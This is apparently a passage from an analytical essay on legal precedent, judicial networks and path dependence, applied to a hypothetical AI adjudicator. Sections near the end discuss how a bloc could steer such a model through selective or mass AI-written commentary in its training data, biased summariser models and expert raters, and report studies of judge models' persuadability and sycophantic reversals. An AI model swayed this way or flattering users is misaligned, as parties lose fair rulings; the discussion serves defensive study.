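The Supreme Court adopted most of the theory's account of removal in four steps. The first was *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), which concerned a board that supervises the auditors of public companies. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members, and only for cause. The Court assumed that the President could likewise dismiss the commissioners only for cause, and it held that Congress could not put two layers of protection between the President and an official. It left single layers of protection in place, and no party had asked it to reconsider *Humphrey's*. But it returned to the broad language of *Myers* and declined to extend *Humphrey's*.

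*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) removed the protection against at-will dismissal for an agency head who ran the agency alone rather than as part of a commission. More importantly, it rearranged the rule and its exceptions so that presidents could dismiss officials at will unless one of two exceptions applied. The exceptions were for expert commissions that did not wield substantial executive power and for lesser officials with limited duties. The Court also wrote that the 1935 ruling's description of the FTC had not withstood the test of time.

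In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), defenders of the Federal Housing Finance Agency tried to distinguish *Seila Law* by arguing that the agency, which also had a single director, had less power over private citizens and businesses. The Court replied that the extent of an agency's powers made no difference. Justice Elena Kagan had dissented in *Seila Law* but accepted the result in *Collins* because she considered herself bound by the earlier ruling. As Ballotpedia notes, neither decision fully overruled *Humphrey's*.

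President Trump raised the remaining question in March 2025 when he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without giving any of the reasons the law required. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. A district court ruled for her, and an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling because *Humphrey's* had concerned the same restriction at the same agency. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed the district court 6–3. It held that the FTC plainly exercised executive power, since it issued binding rules, enforced them and sued in the government's name. The majority added that "If anything more is left of Humphrey's," it was overruled.

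Much of the justification for the last step came from the earlier ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that keeping *Humphrey's* would mean departing from almost every later decision on the subject. The majority even drew on *Morrison*, a case the theory's supporters had lost. In a footnote to that decision, the Court had conceded that the FTC's powers would now count as executive to some degree, and the majority cited this as an admission that *Humphrey's* failed its own test.

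The three dissenters objected that the decision unsettled practice dating back to the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, and that the majority had left out historical evidence that didn't suit it. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be different. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court had upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts named the courts and the Federal Reserve as bodies that might lack executive power, but didn't name agencies such as the EEOC.

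The link to the Society is visible in the opinion, but its importance is hard to judge. The majority cites a 2023 article on the removal power by Aditya Bamzai and Saikrishna Prakash, and Prakash had written an influential defence of the unitary executive with Calabresi in 1994. But it also cites Akhil Amar, a liberal professor at Yale, and relies heavily on *Myers*, decided 56 years before the Society existed. The argument predates the Society, whose members kept making it after it had lost and supplied evidence and vocabulary that lawyers could use before a more sympathetic court.

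### Ideas or appointments?

The Society describes itself as a forum for debate. It invites prominent liberals to its conferences, and one member, Michael Carvin, called it a cross between a think tank and a debating society. Its national office doesn't claim credit for what members do elsewhere, a policy that Teles called "boundary maintenance". But it does claim credit for the ideas. Eugene Meyer, who then led the Society, told Hollis-Brusky that the debate over originalism would not have got so far without it. McGinnis (2015), a sympathetic reviewer of her book, saw a tribute to the Society in the fact that the academic culture it was meant to counter now studies it. The Washington Examiner's *Join the Argument* praised the book's research but objected to the jargon of its label for the Society, "political epistemic network".

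A simpler explanation for the change in the law is that elections changed who sat on the Court. The constitutional text was the same in 1988 as in 2026, and so was much of the historical evidence. The precedents had changed, but mainly because newer justices had written new ones. In 1988 one justice accepted the unitary executive theory. In 2026 all six justices in the majority were Republican appointees, and all three dissenters were Democratic appointees. If Democrats had won one or two more presidential elections, *Humphrey's* would probably still be law.

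But the appointing president's party doesn't fully explain how justices vote. Five of the seven justices who rejected the theory in *Morrison* were also Republican appointees. Conservatives needed Republican presidents who would choose judges committed to particular ideas, and the Society made such judges easier to identify. Balls and Strikes, an outlet critical of the Society, cites an estimate that 85 percent of the appeals court nominees in Trump's first term had ties to it. Oregon State University's *Actors in the Judicial Process* cites research by Bird and McGee, who counted roughly 30 percent of all federal appeals judges as active members. Programmable Mutter's *Four Theses on the Conservative Legal Movement* argues that the Society both spreads ideas and distributes jobs, and that neither makes sense without the other.

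Liberals have networks too. An early member of the Federalist Society recalled that liberalism at Yale Law School had been "a way of life", with its own people and books, and that conservatives wanted an equivalent. Liberal lawyers later founded the American Constitution Society, whose 2015 summary of Hollis-Brusky's book lists getting "the right kinds of Justices" appointed as one of the Federalist Society's methods. Hollis-Brusky expects such networks to displace one another as their members gain and lose power, because experiments can't refute a theory of constitutional meaning as they can a scientific theory.

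### Judges who took an economics course

The removal cases cannot separate the effect of new ideas from the effect of new appointments, because both changed at once. A study of judges who were already on the bench comes closer. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught economics to sitting judges in an intensive two-week course. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) examined how the judges' work changed afterwards.

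Corporations and pro-business foundations paid for much of the course. Its organiser, Henry Manne, recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each and stressing the course's relevance to competition law. All eleven paid within weeks. By 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended, including both Democratic and Republican appointees. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, praised the teaching.

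The study compares each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. For about a decade, more judges applied than the course could take, and the organisers admitted them in order of application, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges probably did not receive different kinds of cases after the course. The data cover about 200,000 appeals court decisions and a million criminal sentences.

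Ash and colleagues measured changes in judges' language using software that represents words as points in space, with related words close together. They calculated how close each opinion was to a list of terms such as "externalities", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". After the course, judges' opinions moved towards this vocabulary by about 0.3 standard deviations. The shift was larger before 1987, when the ideas were newer, at about half a standard deviation. Judges did not begin to use more statistical language, so they seem to have adopted the concepts of economics without its methods of measurement.

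Their rulings changed too. Judges became about 16 or 17 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes and a statistically insignificant 4 points for drug crimes. Milton Friedman, who taught on the course, favoured legalising drugs, so the smaller increase for drug crimes is consistent with what the judges had heard.

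These results have several weaknesses. Votes against agencies were already changing in the three years before judges attended, so some judges may have enrolled because their views were shifting, although this earlier trend disappears in some versions of the analysis. The design captures only the first few years after the course, and the effect on language faded later. The results also do not show how judges who never attended would have responded. The organisers kept sending judges material and inviting them to events, and Republican appointees who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, so these contacts may have mattered as well as the lessons.

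Ash and colleagues roughly estimated that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting on the appeals courts between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. If that is about right, two weeks of teaching had a lasting effect on American law, because the judges who attended wrote more than 28,000 lead opinions, which later appeals court decisions cited over 300,000 times.

The course taught judges only mainstream economics. Liberal economists were among the invited lecturers, but George Priest, who taught regularly on the course, observed that they spoke on topics where their politics hardly mattered. A course can therefore push judges in one direction through its choice of subjects, even if it teaches each subject honestly. The training may even have improved some rulings. In an earlier study, Baye and Wright found that parties were less likely to appeal the competition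 rulings of judges with this kind of training, perhaps because the judges understood the economics better.

### An adjudicator with no seats to fill

An AI adjudicator wouldn't retire, so a bloc of communities couldn't wait for a vacancy and fill it, but somebody would decide when to replace the model, what to train its successor on and which version to install. Whoever chose the next version would replace the whole court at once, whereas an American president fills one of nine seats at a time. Choosing the judge falls outside the definition of slow capture, which concerns disputes and arguments. A bloc could still prepare for that choice as the Society did, by spending years making one theory of the charter respectable and then recommending the version that best applied it.

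Theories of interpretation could also reach an adjudicator without anyone replacing it. Current AI systems learn from enormous amounts of text, and an adjudicator might also consult commentary on the charter while deciding a dispute. Suppose the bloc's scholars persuade the adjudicator to adopt the cost rule, which lets a community recover what it spent on a member who leaves. A community that had spent 100,000 on someone who now owns 200,000 could then charge them 0.50 of their wealth, even if the adjudicator had previously allowed at most 0.30.

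An adjudicator could protect itself against the bloc's earlier tactics by returning to the charter instead of extrapolating from its past rulings. That would not help here, because the bloc has changed how the adjudicator reads the charter. Rerunning the disputes in shuffled order would not reveal the problem either. Every copy would apply the same theory in every sequence, and *c* would end up near 0.50 each time.

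The commentary could be accurate but selective. The bloc could fund careful research into what communities lose when educated members leave, but none into the harm to people who cannot afford to go. Each article might survive expert review, just as each ruling in a well-chosen set of disputes can be correct. The Manne course suggests that such selective teaching can influence experienced professionals even when they know who is paying for it.

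An AI may respond to different qualities in an argument than human judges do. Hollis-Brusky thinks a legal claim gets its authority mostly from the position of the people who make it, which is why the Society took such care with its members' careers. A model trained on text might give more weight to how often a claim appears. If so, a bloc wouldn't need prestigious professors. It could have AI systems write thousands of articles, whereas supporters of the unitary executive needed years to produce a few dozen. Developers could remove near-duplicates and favour trusted sources, but the bloc would then have a reason to influence which sources they chose. This argument is inferred from how such systems learn. Researchers can separately test how easily AI judges are persuaded.

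Two less obvious routes of influence also have counterparts for an AI adjudicator. Ash and colleagues cite evidence that when Supreme Court justices hire clerks with different politics, the justices' votes sometimes shift. An adjudicator might rely in the same way on smaller models to summarise the commentary, and those summaries could favour one theory without the adjudicator seeing what they left out. The Society's role as an audience might also carry over. If developers improved the adjudicator by asking legal experts to rate its decisions, and most of those experts had learned the bloc's theory, the next version would learn it from their ratings.

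Rival scholars are the obvious defence, but poor communities may be unable to pay for them. An AI adjudicator could partly compensate by developing the best opposing reading itself before every ruling, which would cost far less than founding a second society. It would still choose between the two readings using habits learned in training. To measure how much the bloc's commentary had shaped those habits, engineers would need to compare the adjudicator with a model trained without that commentary. If the commentary was part of the original training data, they would have to train the comparison model from scratch.

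## How rulings build on one another

A bloc that wins one dispute over exit charges gains more if the adjudicator reasons from that ruling in later disputes. How much more depends on what part of the ruling is binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three answers: a rule, the principles behind the decision, or a judgement about how the reasons on each side balanced. The philosopher John Horty has developed the third into a mathematical account of precedent.

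### A ranking of reasons

In Horty's account, a dispute is a set of factors, each favouring one side. The judge picks a winner and gives one or more of the winner's factors as the reason. The ruling ranks that reason above all the loser's factors. Later judges may decide as they like, as long as no new ranking contradicts one already in the record.

Suppose Ana leaves a community that paid for her education. She agreed to its exit charge as an adult, but the charge takes more than a quarter of her wealth. Her schooling and consent are reasons to uphold the charge, but its size is a reason to reject it. The adjudicator upholds the charge and gives the schooling as its reason. The record now includes a precedent for ranking schooling above a heavy charge.

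Ben's community also paid for his education and levies a heavy charge, but he is leaving because it mistreated him. The adjudicator can rule for Ben if it gives the mistreatment as its reason, because ranking mistreatment above schooling is compatible with Ana's ruling. It cannot rule for him merely because the charge is heavy, since that would contradict Ana's ruling by ranking a heavy charge above schooling.

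Ben's ruling distinguishes Ana's in the ordinary legal sense. Lawyers usually describe this as narrowing a rule, so that schooling justifies a heavy charge unless the community mistreated the leaver. Courts can also be described as building up a shared ranking of reasons, one dispute at a time. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proves that the two descriptions are equivalent, though he prefers the second.

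On a stricter view, a precedent binds only when the side that won before has at least as strong a case in the new dispute. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), which builds on Horty's work, calls this the result model. Suppose Carla's situation is the same as Ana's except that Carla never agreed to the charge. Under Horty's ranking, Carla loses because the adjudicator gave schooling alone as its reason in Ana's dispute. Under the result model, the ruling in Ana's dispute doesn't decide Carla's, because the community has a weaker case against Carla.

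One ruling settles few of the possible disputes. If exit disputes can involve ten factors, five for each side and each either present or absent, there are 1,024 possible disputes. A rigid rule that schooling always wins would decide 512 of them. Ana's ruling decides 32 under Horty's ranking, because it leaves open any dispute with a new factor on the leaver's side. Under the result model, it decides 16.

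A bloc therefore has an interest in the stated reason as well as the result. If the adjudicator had relied on both schooling and consent, Ana's ruling would have settled 16 disputes under Horty's ranking instead of 32. A repeat player should ask for a reason with as few factors as possible, while a one-shotter on the same side has no cause to care how many it includes.

Past rulings can also contradict one another. *A Modal Logic* gives an example in which a court rules for one plaintiff and then against another whose position was stronger. Both rulings can apply to a third dispute, where one requires the plaintiff to win and the other requires the plaintiff to lose. Each side then has a binding precedent, and the adjudicator cannot choose between them on precedent alone.

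### Filling the gap

The result model is easy to apply when a single number describes each dispute. After a ruling that permits an exit charge of 0.30, the adjudicator must also permit every lower charge, and after a ruling against 0.90, it must forbid every higher one. It could still permit or forbid a charge of 0.60 without departing from any precedent, so binding precedent cannot by itself push the limit upwards. The limit moves when the adjudicator extrapolates from past rulings to decide charges they leave open.

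The bloc's two staged disputes, a win at 0.30 and a loss at 0.90, misled only people who relied on the record. Suppose the adjudicator now adopts the nearest-case rule itself and permits a charge exactly midway between two precedents. The limit is then 0.60. Once the adjudicator permits that charge in an actual dispute, it becomes the highest permitted charge on record, and the limit rises to (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75. The bloc then defends a charge of 0.75, wins, and raises the limit to 0.825.

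Each win halves the remaining distance to the nearest adverse ruling. After *n* such wins, the limit is 0.90 − 0.30 / 2ⁿ.

| Further wins | Limit with an adverse ruling at 0.90 | Most that an owner of 200,000 can lose | Limit with an adverse ruling at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 120,000 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 150,000 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.825 | 165,000 | 0.388 |
| 3 | 0.863 | 172,500 | 0.394 |
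| 5 | 0.891 | 178,125 | 0.398 |

The limit approaches 0.90 but never passes it. If the record contains a ruling against 0.40, the limit stops there, no matter how many disputes the bloc brings. One adverse ruling close to the charter's real limit contains the drift more than any number of rulings farther from it.

How far the limit drifts also depends on how much weight the adjudicator still gives the charter. Suppose it sets each new limit halfway between 0.30, its own reading of the charter, and the midpoint it infers from the record. The limit then rises to 0.45, 0.488 and 0.497, and settles at 0.50, which is far below 0.90 but is what the bloc wanted. If the charter counted for nine tenths of the decision instead of half, the limit would settle at about 0.33.

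Nobody has shown that any court follows such a formula, but legal scholars have described the same movement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, from a 2003 article by the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that rules are unavoidably vague at their margins and that judges can extend precedents there by small steps. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* calls a similar process a "sorites with precedent", after the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. No single grain seems to turn a pile into a heap, and likewise no single step from 0.30 to 0.90 looks like the wrong one.

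An opponent can resist by pointing out where the steps lead. *Precedent Slippery Slopes* (2023) notes that several authors think such slippery slope arguments can be strong where courts follow precedent, though people often treat them as a fallacy. Baker and Mezzetti (2020), in *Analogical Persuasion*, model a judge who has to decide a dispute and then a chain of similar ones. They show that the chain can persuade even a fully rational judge if, among other conditions, a mistake in the present dispute would matter less than one further along.

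But somebody has to make the argument, and a small community that wants its new member to keep 20,000 has little reason to spend time on hypothetical charges of 0.825. The argument can also make an adjudicator too cautious. An adjudicator that feared every later step might forbid a charge it thought lawful, and opponents of exit charges could exploit that.

### Who gets there first

Opponents can use the nearest-case rule too. A rival can challenge a charge just above the limit and, if it wins, lower the limit. If the bloc and the rival take turns, each bringing the dispute that helps it most, the gap closes quickly, but where it closes depends on who starts.

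The limit depends on which side goes first, even when the charter, the parties and the adjudicator's method are the same. If the bloc goes first, it wins at 0.60, the rival then wins at just over 0.75, the bloc wins at about 0.675, and the limit settles at about 0.70. If the rival goes first, it wins at just over 0.60, the bloc answers at about 0.45, and the limit settles at about 0.50. For someone who owns 200,000, the difference between the two limits is about 40,000.

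Hathaway, whose work on path dependence covers this kind of result, separates three mechanisms. First, early rulings become harder to reverse as people plan around them and lawyers learn to use them. Second, the law tends to stay stable for long periods and then change in short bursts, when a new question arises or a legislature or higher court unsettles an old answer. Third, as in Stearns's theory, the order of disputes can decide the outcome when majority preferences are circular, so that one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A.

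The contest between the bloc and its rival is closest to the first mechanism, because each early win limits what the other side can still achieve. Even when their resources are equal, the side that first brings a new question to the adjudicator has an advantage. A community that waits for a real grievance will usually bring its case later than one that stages its disputes.

*Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, Depoorter and Rubin's survey of economic research on judge-made law, cites Mark Roe's argument, similar to Hathaway's, that initial conditions and evolutionary accidents can change the course of the law. The survey also describes a contrasting model by Thomas Miceli, in which stronger precedent slows legal change but doesn't alter its direction.

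The two views differ on what sets the direction of the law. In Miceli's model, it depends on judges' biases and on which disputes people litigate. Under the nearest-case rule, it depends on the record itself, so early rulings affect where the law ends up as well as how fast it gets there. An adjudicator that extrapolated heavily would resemble Hathaway's courts more than Miceli's.

### Biased judges and the Cardozo theorem

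In the nearest-case calculation, the adjudicator has no preferences of its own. Judges do, and *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) examines whether the law can still improve when biased judges make it. Its example is a dog that bites a stranger. Two numbers, each from 0 to 1, measure how aggressive the dog is and how quietly the victim behaved. Ideally, the owner pays if the numbers add up to at least 1.

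Judges in the model use simpler rules. The first judge considers only the dog's aggressiveness and makes owners liable above some threshold. A later judge can distinguish that ruling by adding the victim's behaviour, with one threshold for gentle dogs and another for fierce ones. Gennaioli and Shleifer also consider judges who rule only on the breed in the case before them. They would leave scattered, narrow rulings, and later judges would fill the gaps according to their own biases.

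A judge can remove most of an earlier ruling's effect by distinguishing it. Suppose the first judge makes every owner liable for every bite. A later judge who dislikes that rule can accept it but add that owners are liable only if the victim did nothing at all to provoke the dog. Hardly any owner would then have to pay, although the old ruling would still formally stand.

Even so, Gennaioli and Shleifer find that distinguishing improves the law on average, as long as it doesn't take judges too much effort, because each new consideration brings in facts the old rule ignored. In a later version of the work, they called the result the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another". The theorem is that legal evolution cancels out judges' biases and makes the law more precise.

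A numerical example shows how these two benefits differ. Suppose wrongly excusing an owner does as much harm as wrongly blaming one, but each biased judge minds one of these mistakes three times as much as the other. An owner-friendly judge who looks only at aggressiveness then sets the threshold at 0.75. The table shows how many disputes the resulting rules get wrong.

| Rule | Disputes decided wrongly | Wrongly for the owner | Wrongly for the victim |
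|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-friendly judge considers aggressiveness only | 31% | 28% | 3% |
| Owner-friendly judge adds the victim's behaviour | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| Victim-friendly judge adds the victim's behaviour | 20% | 2% | 18% |

Adding the victim's behaviour removes more than a third of the mistakes, whichever judge adds it. But nine in ten of the remaining mistakes favour the side that the last judge preferred. The biases cancel only on average, because owner-friendly judges rule last on some questions and victim-friendly judges on others.

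The average can also go wrong if changing the law takes effort. Selection then works the wrong way, as Gennaioli and Shleifer put it, because a moderate judge may leave a slightly bad rule alone while a judge with extreme views thinks changing it is worth the trouble.

### Why overruling makes law unstable

The cancelling depends on judges keeping their predecessors' decisions and adding to them. *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) studies judges who can instead discard the old threshold and choose their own. A judge does so when the squared distance between the old threshold and the one they prefer is at least twice their personal cost of overruling.

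Suppose victim-friendly judges prefer a threshold of 0.25, unbiased judges 0.50 and owner-friendly judges 0.75. If overruling reduces a judge's utility by 0.05, judges will overrule a threshold only if it is at least 0.32 from the one they prefer. The two biased groups therefore overrule each other indefinitely. Unbiased judges leave both groups' thresholds in place, and if an unbiased judge decides first, the threshold stays at 0.50 permanently. If the loss of utility falls to 0.03, each group overrules the other two.

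These changes do not improve the law on average, because biased judges undo good rules as readily as unbiased judges undo bad ones. The law settles on the best rule if unbiased judges find overruling easier than biased judges do, but only if the biased judges' views are not too extreme.

Depoorter and Rubin trace the idea that litigation would cure such problems to Paul Rubin and George Priest, who argued in 1977 that bad rules harm people more than good ones, so people challenge them more often and courts eventually replace them. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, this process fails when parties know the judges' leanings, because they appeal when the court is sympathetic, whether the existing rule is good or bad. If the parties disagree enough about their chances to make litigation worthwhile, the law swings as much as it would if overruling were no burden to judges.

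### What is left with one adjudicator

A single adjudicator with stable views would avoid these swings. It would have no opponents on the bench to overrule, and would revisit its own threshold only if its view of the charter had changed substantially.

Litigants in human courts can sometimes choose their judge, but communities under a single AI adjudicator could not. Depoorter and Rubin describe a model by Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi in which this choice shifts precedent. Plaintiffs take borderline claims to judges who favour plaintiffs, so judges who favour defendants see fewer such claims and set fewer precedents. Over time, precedent comes to favour plaintiffs, and all judges follow it, even if no plaintiff cares about future disputes.

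But biases would also stop cancelling out. In the dog example, an owner-friendly adjudicator would write both the first rule and the improved one, and most of its remaining mistakes would still favour owners. The law would become more precise but no more balanced, and an observer who counted only mistakes would think the adjudicator was steadily improving.

Horty's defence of precedent is also weaker when there is only one adjudicator. He sees the common law as a piecemeal, distributed process through which many courts create a social ranking of reasons. A single adjudicator would still build the ranking piecemeal, but the ranking would contain only that adjudicator's values. Barber (2023), in *Why Precedent Works*, describes precedent as depending on one judge's ability to constrain another, and points out that its rules are often not specific enough to explain that constraint. An adjudicator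 that follows its own rulings has no colleague to object when it interprets them loosely.

A panel of differently trained models could restore some of the diversity, but it could also produce the voting circles that Stearns describes. Even a large and varied panel might not protect the charter from a bloc. Biases cancel when they push the law in opposite directions. A bloc that chooses which disputes over exit charges to bring pushes every judge in the same direction, so adding judges would not cancel its influence.

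### Erosion before overruling: from Knox to Janus

Gennaioli and Shleifer treat distinguishing and overruling separately, and don't model how a judge chooses between them. In practice, a court can distinguish a precedent to prepare for overruling it. The US Supreme Court did this with its precedent on the fees that public-sector unions charged employees who refused to join.

In *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), the Court held that a union could charge non-members for the cost of negotiating on their behalf, but not for its political campaigns. The non-members had relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and the amendment's wording has not changed since.

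In *Knox v. SEIU* (2012), a California union had levied a temporary extra charge to fight two ballot measures without giving non-members a new chance to opt out. Seven justices ruled against the union. Five of them went further and held that a union needed non-members' explicit consent to such charges, a question the Court had not agreed to hear. They also described the main justification for compulsory fees as "something of an anomaly".

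In *Harris v. Quinn* (2014), the same five justices considered home-care workers in Illinois. The state paid these workers, but the patients hired and dismissed them. The majority held that *Abood* did not apply because the workers were not full public employees. It criticised *Abood*'s reasoning at length but did not overrule it, although the workers had asked it to.

The teachers who brought *Friedrichs v. California Teachers Association* wanted *Abood* overruled. Only the Supreme Court could do that, so they conceded in the lower courts that they had to lose and asked those courts to rule against them quickly. The justices heard the case in January 2016. Antonin Scalia died the next month, and the remaining justices split 4–4, which left *Abood* in place.

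Neil Gorsuch took Scalia's seat in 2017. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court overruled *Abood* by five votes to four and required a non-member's consent for any fee. The majority based its decision partly on the earlier opinions, reasoning that unions could not claim to have relied on *Abood* because the Court had been expressing doubts about it since *Knox*. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority was citing its own gratuitous criticisms as grounds for overruling.

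The National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation, which opposes compulsory union fees, was a repeat player whose lawyers argued *Knox*, *Harris* and *Janus*. They didn't control the whole sequence. Other lawyers brought *Friedrichs*, and nobody could plan for Scalia's death, which may have delayed the result by two years before Gorsuch's appointment restored the majority.

New appointments explain less here than in the cases on the President's power to dismiss officials. Four of the five justices in the *Janus* majority had also been in the *Harris* majority, and the fifth, Gorsuch, had replaced another member of it. Yet the Court stopped short of overruling the earlier precedent in 2014 and overruled it in 2018. One explanation is that *Knox* and *Harris* made overruling easier, in Gennaioli and Shleifer's sense, by supplying arguments and weakening the unions' claim to have relied on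 the old rule. Alternatively, one of the five may not yet have been willing in 2014, or the majority may have preferred a narrow ground while one was available. The published opinions do not show which explanation is correct.

In Horty's terms, the result in *Harris* was compatible with *Abood* because it rested on a new factor, the workers' unusual employment, and left the old ranking of reasons intact. The damage to *Abood* came from criticisms of it that were not needed to decide the case. An adjudicator that took only results and stated reasons from its record, as in Horty's account, would give such remarks no weight. One that consulted the full text of its past opinions might treat the remarks as reasons, and a bloc could then benefit from a dispute it lost if the ruling contained a doubt it could quote later.

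## What changes when the adjudicator is an AI

AI systems already draft decisions in real disputes, although a person still signs them. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* handles two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, if both parties agree to use it. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft. The association reports that early cases finished 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less.

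The association insists that the human arbitrator always decides the outcome. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes its chief technology officer as saying the idea is "to let the AI lead" while a person reviews and validates the output. Either way, human review would be weak protection against slow capture, because a reviewer sees one award at a time and slow capture can happen without any award that a careful reviewer would reject.

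Arbitrators don't ordinarily have to follow earlier awards. But the American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled, according to its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. Earlier awards can therefore influence the system's decisions even without a rule of precedent.

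Suttle cites Northwestern University research suggesting that 60 percent of US judges use AI tools in judicial work. IBM is working with German regional courts on systems for tasks that include drafting judgments, while guidelines for Irish judges caution against relying on AI for legal analysis. In 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that AI appeared to have largely drafted. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian annulment of this kind and raises the question of how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI if the award contained no glaring mistakes.

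### How easily advocates sway AI judges

A rich community can usually afford better advocates than a poor one, so it matters how far a good advocate can sway an AI judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 disputes from appeal courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge dissented in each case, so competent lawyers had disagreed about the answer. Four language models of differing ability acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides.

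In each trial, the experimenters picked a dispute at random and gave the judge model the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. They ran about 24,000 trials across 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with more or less time to reason. Because each advocate's side was chosen at random, the merits of the disputes should have averaged out. If an advocate's skill made no difference, that advocate would have won about half the time.

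Every judge model favoured the stronger advocates. On average, these advocates won 58 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge, and 63 to just over 90 percent in the most unequal pairings. The table shows the results for six of the judges, including two further tests. In one, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two arguments. In the other, the judge first decided without any arguments, then saw the facts again with an argument only for the side it had decided against.

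| Judge model | Stronger advocate wins, average of all pairings | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pairing | Ruling changes when the arguments swap places | Ruling changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69% | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
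| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano, a small model run here with minimal reasoning, looks the hardest to persuade in the first two columns. But the other columns suggest that it could hardly tell a strong argument from a weak one. It changed more than half its rulings when the arguments swapped places, and it usually accepted the argument when given only one side. The larger commercial models at the top of the table were also hard to persuade, but apparently because they relied more on their own analysis.

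The legal substance of the arguments had some effect. In eight contests, a model argued against another copy of itself, and only one copy was given the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight, though usually by a small margin. The judge models also seemed to respond to something that lawyers don't. They consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed with each other on only 100.

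In 100 evenly balanced disputes over exit charges, a judge like the three leading models would decide about 60 for a bloc with the better advocate. The bloc would get this advantage without settling any disputes. But the study included only hard disputes, and the advocate's skill would probably matter much less in a dispute over a charge of 0.90. Opponents could also remove most of the advantage by using the same AI advocate as the bloc. Suttle points out that nobody knows whether these models are easier to persuade than human judges, because no one has run the same experiment on humans.

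### Do models follow precedent more closely than judges?

A bloc that has built up a favourable record gains most from an adjudicator that follows precedent closely. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but failed.

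The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a second experiment, which Posner described in a lecture in April 2026. Human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner thinks this may be a weakness as well as a strength. He asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" because students also apply rules rigidly.

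These experiments suggest that models closely follow law that clearly governs a dispute. They don't show how far a model would stretch an old ruling to cover a new dispute. The experiment by Yao and colleagues on refund claims is more relevant here. In it, past decisions mattered mainly when the facts were nearly identical. If an adjudicator behaved the same way, the bloc would gain little from a dispute involving a sympathetic community and a rich leaver. It would do better to pursue a series of disputes over exit charges, each only slightly different from the one it had just won.

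A model may not treat its own earlier answers as a human court would. In a variant of their one-sided test, Suttle and Lillis showed each AI judge its original decision along with the opposing argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 55 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent when it saw only the opposing argument. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less often, with the rate falling from 17 to 11 percent. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models can pick up in training. Having two opposing parties would largely neutralise this tendency, because the model could not agree with both. Designers would still have to measure how strongly a model adheres to its own rulings, because they could not infer this from its general ability.

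### How past rulings reach an AI

Caputo compares precedent in law with training data in AI. A judge finds patterns in earlier cases and extends them to a new one, and a language model does much the same with patterns in its training text. In both fields, when several extensions fit the past equally well, the choice between them depends on values. An important difference for slow capture is that a lawyer can name a precedent, distinguish it or ask a court to overrule it. Nobody can do this with a single training example, because its influence is spread across billions of numbers inside the model.

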